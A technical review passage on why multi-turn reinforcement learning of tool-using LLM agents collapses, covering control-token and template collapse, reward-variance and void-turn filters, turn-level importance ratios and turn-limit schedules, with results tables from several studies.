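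How far a critic protects correct turns depends on PPO's parameter $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the weight in LLDS. Suppose the critic estimates a reward of 0.4 before a search and 0.7 after it, but the trajectory then fails and earns 0. At $\lambda = 0$, the search's advantage is the change in the estimate, +0.3. At $\lambda = 1$, it is the final reward minus the earlier estimate, −0.4, so PPO penalises the correct search, though less than the next turn, whose advantage is −0.7. GRPO gives both turns the same advantage. Xue and colleagues note that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that trained models to reason without tools, used $\lambda = 1$.

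Lazy likelihood displacement does not clearly distinguish GRPO from PPO either. Any method that lowers the probability of some tokens can also lower the probability of similar ones, and Deng and colleagues did not track the likelihood of correct responses under PPO. They also did not rule out mismatch between the sampling and training programs as a cause of their collapses. They sampled with vLLM, and in the VeXact study, GRPO runs that sampled with vLLM collapsed while an exactly matched run stayed stable. The two causes could also reinforce each other, because the same mismatch distorts the importance ratio more when a token is improbable.

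## Malformed tool calls and reasoning that ignores the input

Training can also break down without any unfamiliar text from the environment. A policy may stop writing tool calls that software can read (control-token collapse), or it may keep writing fluent reasoning that no longer depends on the task (template collapse).

### Tool calls that lose their contents

Control tokens are special tokens that software uses to parse a model's output. One opens a tool call, another closes it, and a third ends the model's turn. If the model misplaces one, the software may not find the call.

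Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses*, tracked these tokens while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. They used 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a user makes several requests and the model has to call the right tools for each. Two thirds of the tasks initially lack a function or a piece of information that the model needs. A trajectory could last up to 30 turns, and it earned a reward of 1 if the model made the necessary calls and left the environment in the correct final state, and 0 otherwise.

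They sorted the outputs into four states:

| State | Output |
|---|---|
| Healthy tool call | A valid call between matching opening and closing markers |
| Healthy response | Ordinary prose without tool markers |
| Polluted | Stray or missing markers, such as an end-of-turn marker inside a call |
| Collapsed | An opening marker followed at once by the end-of-turn marker, or the end-of-turn marker alone |

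Early in GRPO training, Qwen2.5 kept tool calls clearly separate from prose. Fragments of tool markers then began to appear in its prose, and eventually almost all of its outputs were empty. The reward dropped suddenly, while the KL divergence spiked and stayed high. Qwen3 deteriorated less abruptly, but its score on held-out BFCL-V3 tasks fell from 12.5 to 1.5 per cent.

Hao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes some control tokens far too likely because nothing in the training protects the structure of a call. This does not fully explain why training would reinforce empty calls, which do not complete tasks. The reinforcement may come from tasks with missing information. In some turns of these tasks, the correct action is to make no call, so an empty output might do no harm and still be reinforced by the reward for the whole trajectory. The paper does not test this.

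The run does not recover because, once every attempt at a task has collapsed, they all earn 0, so every advantage is zero. Only the KL penalty still pulls the policy back towards working calls, and its weight in these runs was just 0.0001.

### The same model in another format

Hao and colleagues argue that the collapsed model can still use tools. They tested Qwen2.5 before and after GRPO on ACEBench, whose tools were not in the training data, using two call formats. The score fell from 31.6 to 0 per cent in Qwen's own format, which training had also used, but only from 26.0 to 24.8 per cent in ACEBench's format.

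This is good evidence that GRPO had damaged one way of writing calls and left most of the model's original ability intact. But that ability was limited to single-step tasks. The model scored 0 on multi-turn tasks in ACEBench's format both before and after training, so the test cannot show whether GRPO would leave multi-turn ability intact.

### Adding supervised examples

The same study compared several ways of adding correct examples to GRPO. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. Others either replaced one attempt in each group of eight with a correct solution or gave the model a hint in two of the eight.

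The interleaved runs alternated between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. One version fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to the tasks where all its attempts had failed. Another added written analyses of the model's trajectories, which GPT-5 mini produced. The table gives final scores in per cent, with ACEBench results for Qwen2.5 only:

| Training | BFCL-V3, Qwen2.5 | BFCL-V3, Qwen3 | ACEBench, familiar format | ACEBench, unfamiliar format |
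|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO alone | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 16.8 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.3 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Correct solution in each group | 1.5 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 25.8 |
| Hints | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| Interleaved, solutions | 20.0 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| Interleaved, solutions and analyses | 25.8 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

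Adding solutions or hints to the groups probably failed because it trained the policy on text it would not have written itself. If the supplied solution succeeds and the other seven attempts fail, the solution has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38. GRPO then strongly reinforces tokens that may be very improbable under the policy. With hints, the model writes its response after reading the hint, but the update treats the response as if it had been written without the hint. The KL divergence rose much higher in these runs than in ordinary GRPO.

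Interleaving avoids this problem because the policy samples all the data for its GRPO updates. The supervised phases train every token of a correct call, including the closing marker, whereas a reward of 0 does not indicate which token was wrong. Hao and colleagues attribute the greater stability to keeping the supervised and GRPO updates separate.

However, the comparison also changed the learning rate and the number of consecutive GRPO steps. Fine-tuning used ten times GRPO's learning rate, and a separate test found smaller gains when fine-tuning used the lower rate. The interleaved Qwen2.5 runs had at most 150 GRPO steps in a row, while the plain run had 300.

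Fine-tuning before GRPO kept Qwen2.5 from collapsing, but GRPO then added only half a percentage point. Qwen3 improved for a while after fine-tuning and then collapsed. Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a mismatch between prompts. The GRPO prompts contained an empty reasoning block, which stops Qwen3 from reasoning before it acts as it normally does, but the fine-tuning examples did not contain this block.

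They also write that they removed the block during gradient updates. If the training software computed the responses' probabilities without the block in its input, it used a different context from the one in which the model generated them. That mismatch alone could destabilise the run.

The supervised examples made the model depend heavily on one format. In ACEBench's format, fine-tuning alone reduced the score from 26.0 per cent to 0, and the two interleaved methods reduced it to 8.8 and 12.0. Even in the format of those examples, every method scored below the untrained model on the new tools. Such narrow learning is unsurprising with 300 tasks and models of under 2 billion parameters. The study did not test whether more data would help.

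### Varied reasoning that fits any task

A policy can write well-formed tool calls while its reasoning no longer depends on the task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) named this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*. Unlike in the Echo Trap, where the policy repeats itself, repeated attempts still differ from one another, but their reasoning would suit any other task equally well.

The definition uses an identity from information theory:

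$$H(Z) = H(Z \mid X) + I(X;Z)$$

- $X$ is the input that the model has read, and $Z$ is the reasoning that it writes next.
- $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the reasoning over all inputs together.
- $H(Z \mid X)$, the conditional entropy, measures how much the reasoning varies between attempts at the same input.
- $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it.

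Suppose that an agent meets two Sokoban positions equally often. In position A it has to push the box left, and in position B it has to push it up. Where the table lists two sentences, the agent writes each of them half the time:

| Regime | Reasoning in A | Reasoning in B | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | "Push left" or "The target is on the left" | "Push up" or "The target is above" | 0.69 | 0.69 |
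| Template collapse | "Plan a route" or "Move the box to its goal" | "Plan a route" or "Move the box to its goal" | 0.69 | 0 |
| Compressed reasoning | "Push left" | "Push up" | 0 | 0.69 |
| Low-entropy collapse | "Plan a route" | "Plan a route" | 0 | 0 |

The entropy curve that engineers usually plot corresponds to $H(Z \mid X)$. Its value is 0.69 for both diverse reasoning and template collapse, so engineers cannot use it to distinguish them. It also falls to 0 for compressed reasoning, where the agent does exactly what each position requires.

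*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) identifies another weakness of entropy as a measure of exploration. Invalid lines of reasoning far outnumber valid ones, so high entropy may mean only that the policy is wrong in many different ways. Checking the format does not help either, because Wang and colleagues found runs with almost perfectly formatted outputs and low mutual information.

Entropy can also spike during template collapse, as it did in the main example in *RAGEN-2* while the reasoning became less dependent on the input. An engineer would have noticed the spike but could not have told from it whether the policy was exploring or had begun to ignore the task.

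### A retrieval test

Mutual information is impractical to compute exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by testing whether the policy can match each sample of reasoning to the prompt that produced it. They take a batch of prompts, with several samples for each, and use the policy to compute the probability of every sample after every prompt. A sample counts as correctly matched if its probability is highest after its own prompt.

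In the Sokoban example, "Push left" is most probable after position A, so the match succeeds. "Plan a route" is equally probable after both positions, so the test does no better than chance. With $P$ prompts, chance accuracy is $1/P$, which is 12.5 per cent for the 8 prompts in their usual batch. A second version of the test takes each sample's average log probability per token under the correct prompt and subtracts its average under a mixture of all the prompts. This difference approaches zero when the reasoning no longer depends on the prompt.

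The test needs no other model, but it takes extra computation. A batch of 8 prompts with 16 samples each requires 1,024 scores instead of 128.

In the run without filtering, retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did, so it could serve as an early warning. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. A correlation of 0.39 is useful but far from decisive. When Wang and colleagues selected prompts by response length, for example, retrieval accuracy reached 91 per cent, but the agent solved only 16 per cent of the puzzles and the run collapsed. Reasoning that merely copies details from the prompt would also score well, because it is easy to match to its source.

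They suggest that shorter reasoning is another sign of template collapse, because reasoning got shorter in all eight sets of runs they plotted. But one of these was a Sokoban run with the filter meant to prevent template collapse, so shortening alone is weak evidence that reasoning has stopped depending on the input.

### Reward differences as the training signal

Wang and colleagues explain template collapse in terms of signal and noise in the gradient. The signal comes from real differences in quality between attempts at the same prompt. The noise comes from chance events and from regularisation, meaning the KL penalty and any entropy bonus. Because regularisation acts regardless of the reward, it may push the policy towards text that suits every prompt.

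The size of the gradient from the rewards has an upper limit:

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)$ is the variance of the rewards for prompt $x$, and $C$ depends on how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to its parameters. If the variance falls by a factor of 100, the limit falls by a factor of 10. When all attempts earn the same reward, only regularisation still changes the policy.

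To test this, *RAGEN-2* sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured both parts of the gradient. As the theory predicts, the reward part grew with the variance while the regularisation part stayed the same. But in an earlier version of the paper, *RAGEN-v2*, the plot scales reach 24 for the reward gradient under PPO and only 0.1 for regularisation. According to the caption, substantial reward gradients also remain when the variance is near zero. Regularisation can therefore outweigh the rewards only on a few prompts, if at all. In an appendix to *RAGEN-2*, the reasoning's dependence on the input stayed stable in runs with a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which adds to the doubt.

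Chance differences in reward are a more plausible source of harm, especially under GRPO. Sokoban subtracts 0.1 for every action, so four failed attempts might score −1.0, −1.0, −1.0 and −0.9. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the last attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it alone had solved the puzzle. The update then reinforces whatever reasoning that attempt contained, although it only failed in one fewer action.

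In a more direct experiment, four Sokoban agents each trained on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance. Success rates were 21.1, 19.5, 10.7 and 11.0 per cent from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, and the measure of input dependence fell from 0.95 to 0.73. The choice of prompts clearly affected both, although the experiment does not show whether regularisation or chance caused the declines.

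### Filtering prompts by reward variance

The remedy ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps those with the highest variance until they account for a set share of the total, usually 90 per cent. If four prompts have variances of 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the first three account for 95 per cent, so the filter drops only the fourth. StarPO-S keeps a fixed proportion of prompts, whereas this filter keeps fewer when most of the variance comes from a few of them. In one Sokoban experiment, the filter kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8.

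These are the best success rates in per cent that Qwen2.5-3B reached during training:

| Task | PPO | PPO, filtered | GRPO | GRPO, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9 | 28.9 | 12.1 | 21.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 67.0 | 77.9 | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 92.6 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 97.9 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 97.9 |

The filter improved average results across the tasks for every algorithm and model tested, including Llama 3.2 and models that read images. It also shortened training steps by 26 to 41 per cent, because fewer trajectories entered the update.

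The size of the gains is less certain. *RAGEN-v2* lists an improvement of 2.3 points for GRPO on Frozen Lake, while the later paper lists a loss of 3.0 points. In other Sokoban experiments with apparently the same settings, the filtered PPO score ranged from 23.6 to 38 per cent. Keeping only the half of the prompts with the lowest variance gave a score of 29 per cent, compared with 17 per cent without a filter. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training on less data per step.

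The filter works best when reward variance differs greatly between prompts. It gave no advantage on Frozen Lake when 80 to 100 per cent of moves were random, because luck then caused most of the differences in reward.

Supervised fine-tuning can make the shortage of signal worse, because a policy that closely imitates its examples produces similar attempts with similar rewards. *RC-GRPO* (2026) addresses this by conditioning attempts on different reward levels so that their scores vary. This improved multi-turn tool use in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the paper's analysis attributes the gains to more informative advantages rather than extra randomness.

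### How much the extra turns matter

Long trajectories give a policy more chances to misplace a marker. Hao and colleagues did not run a single-turn version of their experiment, so they cannot show how much these extra chances contributed to the collapse.

In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in an agent that answers questions about long videos. The agent requests several clips at once, making all its tool calls in one response. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote well-formed calls when the software always chose the most probable token. Within a few steps of GRPO training, which also samples less probable tokens, the model had switched to a different opening marker, often left out closing markers and stopped giving answers.

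The researchers suspect that the model had learned the other marker before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had weaker tool-use habits, kept the right format but stopped calling tools. For Qwen3-VL, the researchers fixed the opening reasoning marker, rewarded closed markers and varied how much of the video the model saw at first. The average format score rose from 0.13 to a peak of 0.64. Malformed calls can therefore occur within a few turns.

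In theory, template collapse can happen without tools or multiple turns, because a single-turn prompt can also produce nearly equal rewards. Extra turns make nearly equal rewards more likely when success depends on every turn. If a policy has a 40 per cent chance of getting each turn right, 16 attempts at a single-turn task almost never all fail. If the task requires five correct turns, the chance of success drops to 1 per cent, and all 16 attempts fail about 85 per cent of the time.

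*RAGEN-2* included single-turn training on Countdown and MetaMathQA. Qwen2.5-3B scored above 90 per cent on both without the filter, so any template collapse there did little harm to its answers. The paper does not report retrieval accuracy separately for these tasks.

Reasoning can deteriorate in single-turn training. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), the average response length fell sharply after about 70 steps because answers without reasoning were improving faster than answers with it. The policy was dropping explicit reasoning, which is a different failure from writing generic reasoning that would fit any input.

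## Filters, turn-level updates and limits on turns

Filtering prompts by reward variance determines which tasks the policy learns from. Other remedies work inside the trajectory by discarding attempts in which a turn went wrong, updating the policy one turn at a time, or limiting the number of turns per attempt.

### The void-turn filter

The filter that stabilised SimpleTIR checks each turn of a sampled trajectory for a complete code block or a final answer. If any turn is void, meaning it has neither, the software sets the loss for the whole trajectory to zero, including earlier turns. This removes the gradients of the improbable tokens and avoids penalising correct early turns. The rule needs no threshold, and Xue and colleagues chose void turns as the signal because they are rare in successful trajectories.

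They compared the filter with four alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B. The alternatives were unstable, so the table gives each method's best score in per cent within 1,000 gradient steps:

| Method | 2024 AIME | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Void-turn filter | 50.5 | 88.4 |
| No filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Leave out the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Leave out the highest importance ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
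| Stop at a void turn but keep the trajectory | 26.1 | 77.3 |

Peak scores do not reflect anything after the peak, so late collapses in the other runs do not explain the filter's lead. Stopping at a void turn gave less than a fifth of the filter's gain on the AIME.

Cao and colleagues later repeated the comparison with and without the filter, using different training data. The same base model averaged 33.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME with the filter and 10.6 per cent without it, over 16 attempts per problem. The filter helped again, but both scores were much lower than in the original paper, so results from different papers are hard to compare even when the model is the same.

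This rule keeps most of the mistakes that the agent should learn from, because a program that crashes is still a complete code block. The Horner trajectory, with its faulty first function, would stay in the update even if its final answer were wrong.

Removing attempts that contain void turns also removes any penalty for the void turn itself. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and one of the failures contains a void turn. If the software computes the advantages before it removes that attempt, the remaining three have +1.73, −0.58 and −0.58. The policy is then penalized for a wrong answer but not for a void turn. Xu and colleagues' search agent stopped answering when the penalty for silence was merely no larger than the penalty for a wrong answer.

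The rerun by Cao and colleagues shows no such effect. With the filter, 51.7 per cent of attempts at the 2024 AIME ended in a correctly formatted answer, compared with 31.0 per cent without it. Nearly half the attempts with the filter still ended without one, though some of these may have run out of turns.

Later work gives a reason to keep failed tool calls in training. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong action into trajectories and compared how Qwen3-4B continued before and after GRPO. On Frozen Lake, the trained model chose the better next action in 65.7 per cent of these cases, and task completion rose from 38.6 to 51.3 per cent. On a multi-turn programming task, completion rose from 22.9 to 38.5 per cent. In ordinary states, the trained model's next action was better less than half the time. Much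 of the gain from multi-turn training therefore seems to come from learning to recover from errors, and a filter that dropped every trajectory with a failed call might remove the experience the agent needs to learn this.

Xue and colleagues doubt that void turns are a useful signal outside reasoning with tools. The filter assumes that every useful turn contains a tool call or an answer. An assistant that lacks a customer's booking number should ask for it, but the filter would then discard the whole trajectory. *AgentOmnia* reports the opposite fault in failed attempts, where the agent often repeated tool calls until the input was full instead of asking for missing information. For such tasks, the definition of a void turn would at least have to exempt questions to the user.

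### Filtering by tool results and environment faults

The void-turn filter checks only the form of a response. In TAO-RL, Cao and colleagues also consider whether the tools worked. They drop a trajectory if its answer is wrong and none of its tool calls succeeded, on the grounds that its reasoning received no reliable feedback. A wrong trajectory with at least one successful call stays in the update.

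The rule's formula also covers wrong answers that the policy reached without calling a tool, since these contain no successful call either. The policy would then receive no penalty for wrong guesses made without the interpreter.

Their second rule removes questions on which all attempts were correct or all were wrong. With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO already gives these attempts an advantage of zero, so the rule mainly increases the weight of the remaining questions in the average.

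The following averages over six mathematics tests come from their results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filter | 20.7% |
| Both TAO-RL filters | 41.6% |
| Void-turn filter | 43.4% |
| Both TAO-RL filters and extra weight on uncertain tokens after tool calls | 45.4% |

The TAO-RL filters alone did slightly worse than the void-turn filter, so checking whether tools worked brought no clear benefit by itself. The full method's small lead depends on the extra weight it gives uncertain tokens. All these runs used only one tool, a Python interpreter.

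Some trajectories fail for reasons outside the policy's control. A web service may stop responding, a container may shut down, or the program that computes the reward may run out of time. *AgentOmnia* discards all such trajectories. Penalizing them would teach the policy to avoid actions that happened to coincide with a fault.

Trajectories that reach the length limit are harder to judge, since nobody knows whether they would have succeeded. Penalising them all may discourage promising long attempts, while discarding them all means there is no penalty for reaching the limit, which may encourage longer responses. *AgentOmnia* applies basic checks for faults such as repeated tool calls. It discards truncated trajectories that pass and gives a negative reward to those that fail. However, a repeated call is not always a mistake, since an agent may need to query the same status page until a job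 finishes.

When every attempt in a group fails, the same system uses a rollback curriculum. Each training task comes with a known correct trajectory. The system replays the first 20 per cent of that trajectory's turns and lets the policy continue from there. If the correct trajectory has 20 turns, new attempts start after turn 4, then after turn 8 if they all fail again. The replayed part shrinks as the policy improves.

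This gives GRPO successes to reinforce where it would otherwise have none, but it requires a correct solution to every task and an environment in which replaying the same actions always leads to the same state. The final agent raised the pass rate on a difficult set of tasks from 9.2 to 37.1 per cent. Synthetic data and supervised fine-tuning also contributed to that gain, so it does not show how much came from the filters or the curriculum.

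### One importance ratio per turn

Filters leave the update itself unchanged. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, argue that PPO corrects at the wrong scale, because an agent acts in whole turns while PPO computes a separate importance ratio for each token. Their method, SORL, replaces the token ratios in turn $k$ by their geometric mean:

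$$w_k = \Big(\prod_{t \in l_k} \rho_t\Big)^{1/|l_k|}$$

Here $|l_k|$ is the number of tokens in the response $l_k$. If one token in a 100-token response has a ratio of 16 and the others have ratios of 1, the geometric mean is 1.03, and every token in the turn receives that weight. One token can no longer dominate the gradient, but the mean can hide a drastic change in a single token, as it can when taken over a whole trajectory.

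The method was developed after a PPO run on a search task failed. Between about steps 250 and 300, the critic's advantages began to vary widely and the share of valid tool calls collapsed. The gradient norm then exploded and the success rate fell. Shortly before the collapse, the ratios had begun to vary especially widely on tokens that only mark the output format.

Turn-level ratios made the gradients much smaller, but the success rate still dropped sharply at times, and these drops coincided with gradient norms of 1,000 to 2,000. SORL therefore also measures the size of the contribution that clipping removes from each batch, and divides the gradient by that size whenever it exceeds 1. This shrinks the update for batches in which clipping removed a lot, because they probably come from an outdated policy.

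In tests on two question-answering datasets, each averaged over three runs, ordinary PPO peaked and then collapsed, while the full method kept improving. The GRPO version of SORL keeps the rescaling but uses the usual token-level ratios. It also stayed stable on the only dataset used to compare it with ordinary GRPO, which collapsed, so the rescaling may matter more than the turn-level ratios. All these agents answered questions with a search engine, and the stability tests used a single 7-billion-parameter model.

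### Training the last turn first

SORL changes the ratios but still takes its advantages from PPO's critic or GRPO's groups. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives each turn its own comparison group and trains the turns in reverse order.

For the Horner problem, the software would first run one complete trajectory and save the state before each turn. It would then return to the point where the interpreter had printed $v_1 = -7$, sample several final answers and update the policy only on those answers. Next, it would return to the error message, sample several repairs and let the updated policy finish each attempt. Finally, it would return to the first turn.

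A response's advantage is its final reward minus the mean reward of all the responses sampled from the same state. If three of four repairs lead to the correct answer, each of the three has an advantage of +0.25 and the fourth has −0.75. Earlier turns cannot affect this comparison, because all four repairs share them. Later turns also distort it less, because the policy has already practised them and is less likely to make a copying error that leaves a good repair with no reward.

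Reverse-turn training takes far more sampling than GRPO. If every attempt lasts 10 turns, GRPO with eight attempts generates 80 turns. Reverse-turn training with seven new attempts from each saved state generates 395, including the first trajectory, and its total grows with the square of the trajectory's length. The software must also be able to restore earlier states, which is simple for a Python sandbox but often impossible on a live website.

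The paper proves that the method converges to an optimal policy if the later turns stay fixed while the earlier ones are trained. In practice, a single network generates every turn, so an update to the first turn also changes the later ones, and the proof's assumption does not hold.

With Qwen3-8B, RTPO averaged 61.7 per cent over eight tests of mathematics and search, compared with 53.7 for GRPO and 57.7 for SeeUPO, another turn-level method. RTPO's average is about 15 per cent higher than GRPO's. The paper's summary gives the improvement as 21.5 per cent, which is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model.

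The baselines were also at a disadvantage because the model sampled responses from a shortened history, while GRPO computed their probabilities from the full history. When Li, Cao and colleagues gave the model the full history throughout in a second comparison, RTPO's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 33.3 to 66.7 per cent, and SeeUPO's rose from 20.0 to 73.3 per cent.

In that comparison, RTPO averaged 79.1 per cent over four mathematics tests, while Dong and colleagues' method, which branches where entropy rises, averaged 78.2. So, at least for mathematics, what the model could read mattered far more than how training assigned credit.

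### A comparison under common conditions

Papers that propose a remedy usually test it with their own models, data and settings. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead compared several algorithms in one system. For ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, they started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had fine-tuned on successful trajectories. They penalised malformed outputs, added a KL penalty where needed and tuned each algorithm separately. For mathematics with a Python interpreter, they started from the base model.

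The paper's main averages mix percentages with raw game scores, so the table below gives only success rates, in per cent. An AIME problem counts as a success if at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Algorithm | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4 | 57.7 | 83.9 | 50.0 |
| GRPO, averaging within each turn first | 72.6 | 51.3 | 68.7 | 27.6 |
| GRPO, dropping groups with equal outcomes | 49.6 | 46.2 | 82.4 | 54.7 |
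| CISPO | 54.4 | 54.7 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| SAPO | 25.2 | 52.1 | 30.3 | 45.0 |
| GSPO | 78.6 | 72.5 | 82.2 | 51.3 |
| GiGPO | 81.1 | 56.6 | 82.7 | – |
| SAMPO | 92.7 | 77.7 | 88.9 | – |

Stability depended most on how each method handled importance ratios. CISPO and SAPO (unrelated to the search-agent method of the same name) let tokens outside the clipping range keep contributing to the gradient. On ALFWorld, both improved quickly, then collapsed around step 130 as the gradient norm and KL divergence exploded. GSPO, which uses one length-adjusted ratio for each sequence, improved steadily.

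In the SAPO run that collapsed, most tokens outside the range came from failed attempts that had already become much less likely. Leaving such attempts out of the update, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does to limit training-inference mismatch, raised success on ALFWorld from 25.2 to 76.9 per cent for SAPO and from 54.4 to 78.9 per cent for CISPO. Tian and colleagues similarly found that training kept suppressing the same failed responses before a collapse. But ordinary clipping already removes such tokens one by one, so the result may not explain why plain GRPO collapses.

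GSPO's good results in *ARLArena* seem to conflict with those of Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, whose GSPO run collapsed on a search task. The two studies probably define a sequence differently. *ARLArena* splits trajectories into turns before the update, so its sequence ratio covers one turn, much like the ratio in SORL. Its agents also benefited from supervised examples and a KL penalty.

Dropping groups of attempts that all succeeded or all failed helped in mathematics but hurt GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop. Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to losing the effect of the penalty for malformed outputs. Early in training, many groups fail entirely because of format errors. GRPO magnifies small differences in reward within a group, so even a slight penalty strongly discourages malformed outputs, but dropping the group removes this effect. Cao and colleagues could drop such groups safely because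 their rewards were only 0 or 1, so all attempts in such a group earned the same reward.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* suggested giving every trajectory equal weight, whatever its length. The comparison also tests a version of this remedy that gives every turn equal weight instead. This helped on ALFWorld but nearly halved the AIME score. Wang and colleagues suspect that this kind of weighting works badly where lengths vary greatly, as they do in mathematics.

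GiGPO adds a second advantage by comparing actions taken from the same environment state in different attempts. It helped considerably on ALFWorld but not on the other two tasks. SAMPO combines GiGPO's advantages with GSPO's ratios and removes uninformative groups. It had the highest success rate on all three tasks.

### Raising the limit on turns

Allowing fewer turns is a simple way to keep small errors from accumulating. *AgentGym-RL* tested this on a search task. With a limit of 10 turns, the reward rose, but training then became unstable and the agent repeated searches needlessly. With a limit of 5, training was stable, but the reward levelled off early. Starting with a low limit and raising it at fixed intervals eventually gave the highest reward.

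A low limit makes some tasks impossible. If a question needs eight searches, every attempt capped at five turns fails, and the question gives GRPO no training signal. The model therefore learns mainly from easy tasks in the first stage, which could account for some of the stability. Xue and colleagues also raised the limit from 5 turns to 10 after 200 steps. Accuracy improved with more turns on MATH500, but not clearly on the AIME.

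In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to much longer trajectories. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions by searching the web and examining images, with up to 128,000 tokens of input. They raised the turn limit from 25 to 50 and then to 75. For the first few steps, a stronger teacher model also scored the agent's tokens to speed up learning.

A run that allowed 75 turns from the start did no better at first than one that allowed 25, and its validation score then fell. Prolonged teaching might have caused some of the decline, because the teacher stayed active throughout that run and the researchers found that its guidance worked best when kept short.

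The main run later had a different problem. Entropy fell sharply and the reward stopped rising while the agent repeated a narrow set of research habits. Tai and colleagues treat this combination as a sign of collapse, because a fall in entropy alone may only mean the policy has become confident in good actions. They restored the model and optimiser from step 20, then continued with a lower learning rate and a larger reward for entropy.

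The resumed run improved, but the restart changed both the learning rate and the entropy reward, so it is unclear which change helped. Validation after the restart also allowed 75 turns, which alone could have raised the score. The final agent ranked first among agents of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five of six benchmarks.

In AgentOmnia's runs, by contrast, rewarding entropy made responses longer without making trajectories usefully more varied. AgentOmnia used the reward as a general setting, while Tai and colleagues used it only after exploration had collapsed.

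### When the limit changes after training

An agent that trains with many turns may come to depend on them. Zhu and colleagues tested models before and after multi-turn training, giving them eight attempts at each task and varying the number of turns per attempt. The trained models did much better when they had plenty of turns, but their lead shrank when they had few, and on some tasks the untrained model did better. The researchers also calculated how many tasks could be solved within each turn limit. Even where the trained models had lost their lead, they scored well below that number, so the result is not explained by tasks being impossible in so few turns.

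Their measurements of single actions suggest why. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.33 while the average quality of each turn's code fell by 0.10. This decline makes sense under a reward that counts only the final result, because an early mistake doesn't lower that reward if enough turns remain to repair it. Such a decline is a serious weakness where mistakes are irreversible, for example when an agent transfers money or deletes records.

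A schedule that ends at the highest turn limit may encourage this habit. Zhu and colleagues propose varying the limit throughout training, and report that this improved performance across limits and reduced the decline in single actions. Exact rewards for each move also helped on Frozen Lake, where a program can calculate the best action. Few practical tasks allow this. On BFCL, a test of tool calls, methods with finer-grained credit did no better than GRPO when few turns were available.

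Moderately reducing the turn limit may do little harm. Tai and colleagues trained with up to 75 turns but obtained their benchmark results with a limit of 50.

### Starting from examples or from a base model

Most of these remedies also depend on the model that training starts from. Supervised fine-tuning on example trajectories teaches the model the format of tool calls before reinforcement learning begins, so fewer early attempts fail for trivial reasons. In *ARLArena*, adding this step before GRPO raised success on ALFWorld by 20.7 percentage points. A penalty for malformed outputs then added 7.3 points, and a KL penalty added another 18.1. *AgentOmnia* also started with supervised examples but removed the KL penalty because it held back improvement.

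Xue and colleagues prefer to start from a base model, arguing that training on examples first restricts the strategies a policy can discover. They compared their 32-billion-parameter model with ReTool, which began with supervised training, by having another language model classify the reasoning in correct responses from both. Their model built up a solution over several programs in 46.5 per cent of its correct responses, compared with 18.9 per cent for ReTool, and corrected errors in 38.0 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent.

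ReTool was nevertheless more accurate on the 2024 AIME, at 67.0 per cent against 59.9, and the two scored almost the same on the 2025 competition. ReTool also started from a model specialised in mathematics, so neither its higher accuracy nor its narrower range of strategies can be attributed to the supervised examples alone.

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning does not guarantee stability. In experiments by Hao and colleagues, one of two fine-tuned models still collapsed under GRPO, and alternating between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning worked better. *AgentOmnia* uses a milder form of this idea, including 10 to 20 per cent of the reinforcement learning tasks in the fine-tuning data to keep the policy from drifting too far from what it learned during fine-tuning.
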